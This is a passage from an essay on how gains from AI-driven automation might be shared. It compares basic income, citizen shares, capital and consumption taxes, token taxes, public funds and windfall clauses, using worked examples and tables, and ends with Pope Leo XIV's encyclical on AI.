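A basic income also has to grow with the economy to share the gains. Suppose it starts at 20 percent of average income and keeps the same purchasing power, while the economy grows by 18 percent a year, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations. After twenty years it would be worth less than 1 percent of average income, and recipients would have received none of the growth. Owners would have a reason to lobby for this kind of payment, because its cost to them would soon become trivial.

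Shares avoid this problem because the income from them rises with profits. Giving everyone shares is called *universal basic capital*. According to Growiec and colleagues, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2026) regard it partly as insurance. If AI replaces workers, the shares should pay well just when wages fall. They will be worth little if AI disappoints, but people will then still have their wages. At present the shares would pay very little. Nvidia is earning profits at a rate of about $260 billion a year. If the American public owned a tenth of the company and received that share of its profits, each person would get about $77 a year.

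Growiec and colleagues warn that the policy would fail if people could sell their shares or accumulate other people's. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many who needed cash sold them for very little. Within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry, although later sales of state companies to well-connected bankers also contributed. In 1994 the economist John Roemer proposed a system designed to prevent this. Citizens would buy shares with coupons that they could not exchange for money, and the coupons would return to the state when their holders died, much as property did in Skidmore's plan.

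An American law of July 2025 gives children capital, but richer families can add more to it. The government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into a fund of American shares, and the child cannot withdraw it before adulthood. If it grows by 7 percent a year, it will be worth about $3,400 after 18 years. Families may add up to $5,000 a year, and at the same growth rate a child whose parents always added the full amount would have about $173,000, roughly fifty times as much as a child who received only the government's deposit.

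### What to tax

Trammell and Patel recommend high taxes on capital, with rates that rise with the owner's wealth. They accept that such taxes would slow growth more than they do now, because a fully automated economy grows by reinvesting its income. Suppose capital earns 20 percent a year and receives all income, and owners reinvest half of their after-tax income. If the government takes a quarter of the owners' income and gives it to people who own nothing and spend it all, growth falls from 10 percent a year to 7.5 percent.

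| After 20 years, as a multiple of today's output | No tax | 25 percent tax |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Owners' income after tax | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| Everyone else's income | 0 | 1.1 |

The tax reduces the economy's output by more than a third, yet the people without capital receive more than the whole country produces today. If they saved half of what they received, growth would not slow. This is an argument for giving people shares, or requiring them to save part of the money.

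A tax on consumption discourages saving less than a tax on investment returns. Suppose someone can spend £100 now, or invest it at 10 percent and spend £110 next year. If a consumption tax raises all prices by a quarter, they can buy £80 worth of goods now or £88 worth next year, so waiting still gets them 10 percent more. A 50 percent tax on the £10 return would cut that gain to 5 percent. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want consumption taxes to raise much of the revenue while labour's share of income is falling. They think capital taxes will become necessary if AI systems come to use a large part of output for purposes other than human consumption.

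Consumption taxes have another weakness if the aim is to limit the power of the richest. An owner who makes $200 billion a year and spends $1 billion pays tax only on the $1 billion, and can use the rest to buy more companies. Trammell and Patel also point out that if owners expect the tax to fall, they can delay spending until then.

Inheritance taxes may do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. They would tax large inheritances and use the revenue to add to small ones. Their plan is a milder version of Skidmore's, but taxes on large inheritances can still be very unpopular. In November 2025 Swiss voters rejected a 50 percent tax on inheritances above 50 million francs by 78 percent to 22, though very few of them would ever have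 paid it. Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must.

Other proposals tax AI directly. In May 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that the government might take about 3 percent of what AI companies earn each time someone uses a model. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, that would raise about $2 billion a year from the company, or $6 per American. Growiec and colleagues expect such *token taxes* to work for a time, then become less effective as income moves from software to hardware. That conclusion depends on AI companies not keeping large monopoly profits. If one did, a tax on its sales could raise a great deal, though the company might pass part of it on to customers.

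*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, proposes that countries agree to cap the number of robots and the amount of computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. The cap would make machines scarce, as land is, so governments could collect the extra profit without further reducing the number of machines. Builders would have to pay in advance, which would make the charge hard to avoid. But the plan would require close inspections and an agreement among rival countries, and every government would be tempted to sell a few more permits.

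### Building the next factory abroad

Capital can leave a country that taxes it even if no factory moves, because the owners can build the next one elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with the same amount of capital in each of two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment into the other. The table shows the share of the investor's capital that remains in the taxing country if all returns are reinvested in the other country and no capital wears out.

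| | Return of 5% | Return of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After 1 year | 48% | 25% |
| After 5 years | 39% | 1.6% |
| After 10 years | 31% | 0.05% |

At a return of 5 percent, the investor takes just over eight years to have twice as much capital abroad as in the taxing country. At 100 percent, the investor has three times as much abroad after one year. Wear speeds up this shift. If a tenth of the machines in the taxing country wore out each year and the investor replaced them abroad, only 11 percent of the investor's capital would remain in the taxing country after ten years, even at a return of 5 percent.

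The taxing country in the table still has as many machines as it started with, but the other country has far more. This gap may matter more than the lost revenue. Tax havens today have small economies because they have small populations, so large countries can easily put pressure on them. A haven full of robots could outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. Robots would also not need skilled local workers, so they could operate almost anywhere with enough power and materials, perhaps eventually on the open sea or in space.

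Governments could tax owners by where they live instead of where they keep their machines, since most people are less willing to move home than to move their investments. To do this, governments need information from other countries about their residents' assets. More than a hundred governments now exchange details of foreigners' bank accounts automatically, and the EU Tax Observatory estimated in 2023 that this had helped cut offshore tax evasion by about two-thirds in less than ten years. The tax would still fail if the richest owners emigrated, or if they kept their wealth in forms that the exchange does not cover.

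Cooperation on company taxes has been less successful. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits wherever they operate. The United States later threatened to retaliate with a tax of its own. In June 2025 the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies, which include many of the leading AI companies, from the main rules for enforcing the minimum. A much larger group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026.

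### Who pays a tax on capital

Even if every country adopted the same tax, owners could escape it by saving less. Albrecht argues that workers would then bear the tax through lower wages. Suppose savers will invest only if they get 6 percent a year after tax. With a 25 percent tax, machines have to earn 8 percent before tax, so people build fewer machines, until they are scarce enough to earn that much. Workers with fewer machines produce less, so their wages fall.

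The table shows the long-run effect, assuming that capital received a third of income before the tax, workers own no capital, and the government gives all the revenue to workers.

| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of capital | −20% | −35% | −56% |
| Wage | −15% | −13% | −11% |
| Workers' income, including the tax revenue | −1.6% | −2.6% | −3.7% |

Albrecht says that workers lose more when machines can easily replace them. This is true of workers as a group, because so much capital disappears that the tax raises less money, even though wages fall slightly less.

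The losses are small, however, and they are averages. In the middle column, if the government divided the revenue equally, each worker would receive about 11 percent of the old average wage. Anyone who had earned less than about 80 percent of the average would gain. Owners would also pay most of the tax at first, since existing machines would not disappear when their returns fell. If savers accepted a lower return, owners would pay part of the tax permanently.

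Albrecht's objection weakens as labour's share of income approaches zero, because workers then have hardly any wages to lose. Trammell and Patel also point out that if redistribution discouraged people from working, the economy would lose less once output no longer depended on their work. Redistribution would still discourage saving, which would matter more than it does today.

### Public ownership and control

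Citizen shares and nationalisation would divide income in much the same way. Milanovic thinks the main difference is that nationalisation would give the state control of the companies, while citizen shares would leave them without outside control. He takes seriously AI researchers' warnings that companies are racing too hard to examine catastrophic risks properly, and he thinks the case for state control grows stronger the more people believe those warnings.

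That is a reasonable argument if the state is more careful than the companies. But a government funded by AI profits would depend less on its taxpayers, as oil states do. Wilde's warning about governments with economic power also applies here. Trammell and Patel say that if sharing income were the only aim, the state might as well own all the capital and divide the proceeds. They want to keep private ownership because they want to spread power as well as money.

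How much the public gains from nationalising AI companies depends on the price the government pays. If it pays the full market price, it pays the present owners for all the profits that investors expect from AI, and the public gains only if profits exceed those expectations. If it pays much less, investors may be afraid to finance the next industry. Buying early, before anyone expects large profits, would be cheaper, but voters would be taking a risk with public money. Most countries have little opportunity to nationalise AI companies, because the companies are in the United States or China.

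In *Universal Basic Capital*, Garman (2025) proposes a scheme that would partly help such countries. Large companies would transfer some of their shares to a public fund, which would divide the income equally among citizens. Each company's contribution would depend on its sales in the country, so moving its headquarters or data centres abroad would not reduce it. A company could escape only by giving up its customers there, which would deter it only as long as it needed customers.

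Alaska saves part of its oil revenue in a similar publicly owned fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund. Since 1982 the state has paid residents an annual dividend from it, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had not reduced total employment, though more people worked part-time. In 2016, when oil prices were low, the governor cut the dividend by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to it. People who lived entirely on such a dividend would need much stronger legal protection.

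A fund earning 4 percent a year would need about $85 trillion, roughly half of all American household wealth, to pay every American $10,000 a year. At a return of 20 percent, it would need only $17 trillion. High returns would make a public fund much cheaper to set up, but only if the government bought its assets before their prices rose to reflect those returns.

### Promises by companies

Companies could also promise to share their profits without a law requiring it. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies sign a binding commitment to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. They would give up little by signing early, because such profits are unlikely for any one company. In one illustration, a company gives away nothing from profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output,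 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of any profits above 10 percent.

World output is about $120 trillion a year. If Nvidia had signed such a clause, it would owe only about $1.4 billion a year at its current rate of profit, or roughly half of 1 percent of that profit. The clause is designed for a company with profits on the scale of $6 trillion, which would owe about $970 billion, or $120 for every person in the world.

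A company rich enough to owe large sums under a windfall clause might also be powerful enough to avoid paying them, so the clause would need someone outside the company with both the right and the power to enforce it. In 2019, OpenAI limited its first outside investors' returns to 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to its non-profit parent. In its 2025 reorganisation, it replaced the limit with ordinary shares before the limit had ever applied, and the non-profit received a large stake in exchange.

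AI companies have also suggested laws that would cost them money. In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of policies for governments to study in case AI disrupts the economy. The list included taxes on computing power or tokens, and public funds that own part of the AI industry. Unlike a windfall clause, it does not commit the company to anything.

### A second encyclical

Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He presented it alongside Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic.

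Leo XIV extends Leo XIII's concern about land, wages and factories to knowledge and technology, and warns of a new imbalance "when these goods remain concentrated in the hands of a few". He appeals to the older church teaching of the *universal destination of goods*, which holds that the goods of the world are meant for everyone. He wants taxation, social protection and industrial policy to correct "the imbalances created by the concentration of wealth and power". But he rejects the idea that an economy can first create wealth and leave politicians to distribute it afterwards, because "justice concerns every phase of economic activity".

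The Berggruen Institute's *Pope Leo* (2026) treats this as support for universal basic capital. The institute promotes that policy and had argued for it at a Vatican meeting in October 2025, where it presented Leo XIII's call for wider ownership as a model for the age of AI. Leo XIV's words fit the policy well, since shares give people part of the profits from the beginning, but they would also fit higher wages, cheap access to AI, or public ownership. Leo XIII had at least explained how a poor family might come to own something, by saving from its wages. If AI removes those wages, taxes and social protection could keep the family fed, but someone would still have to give the family its first share.
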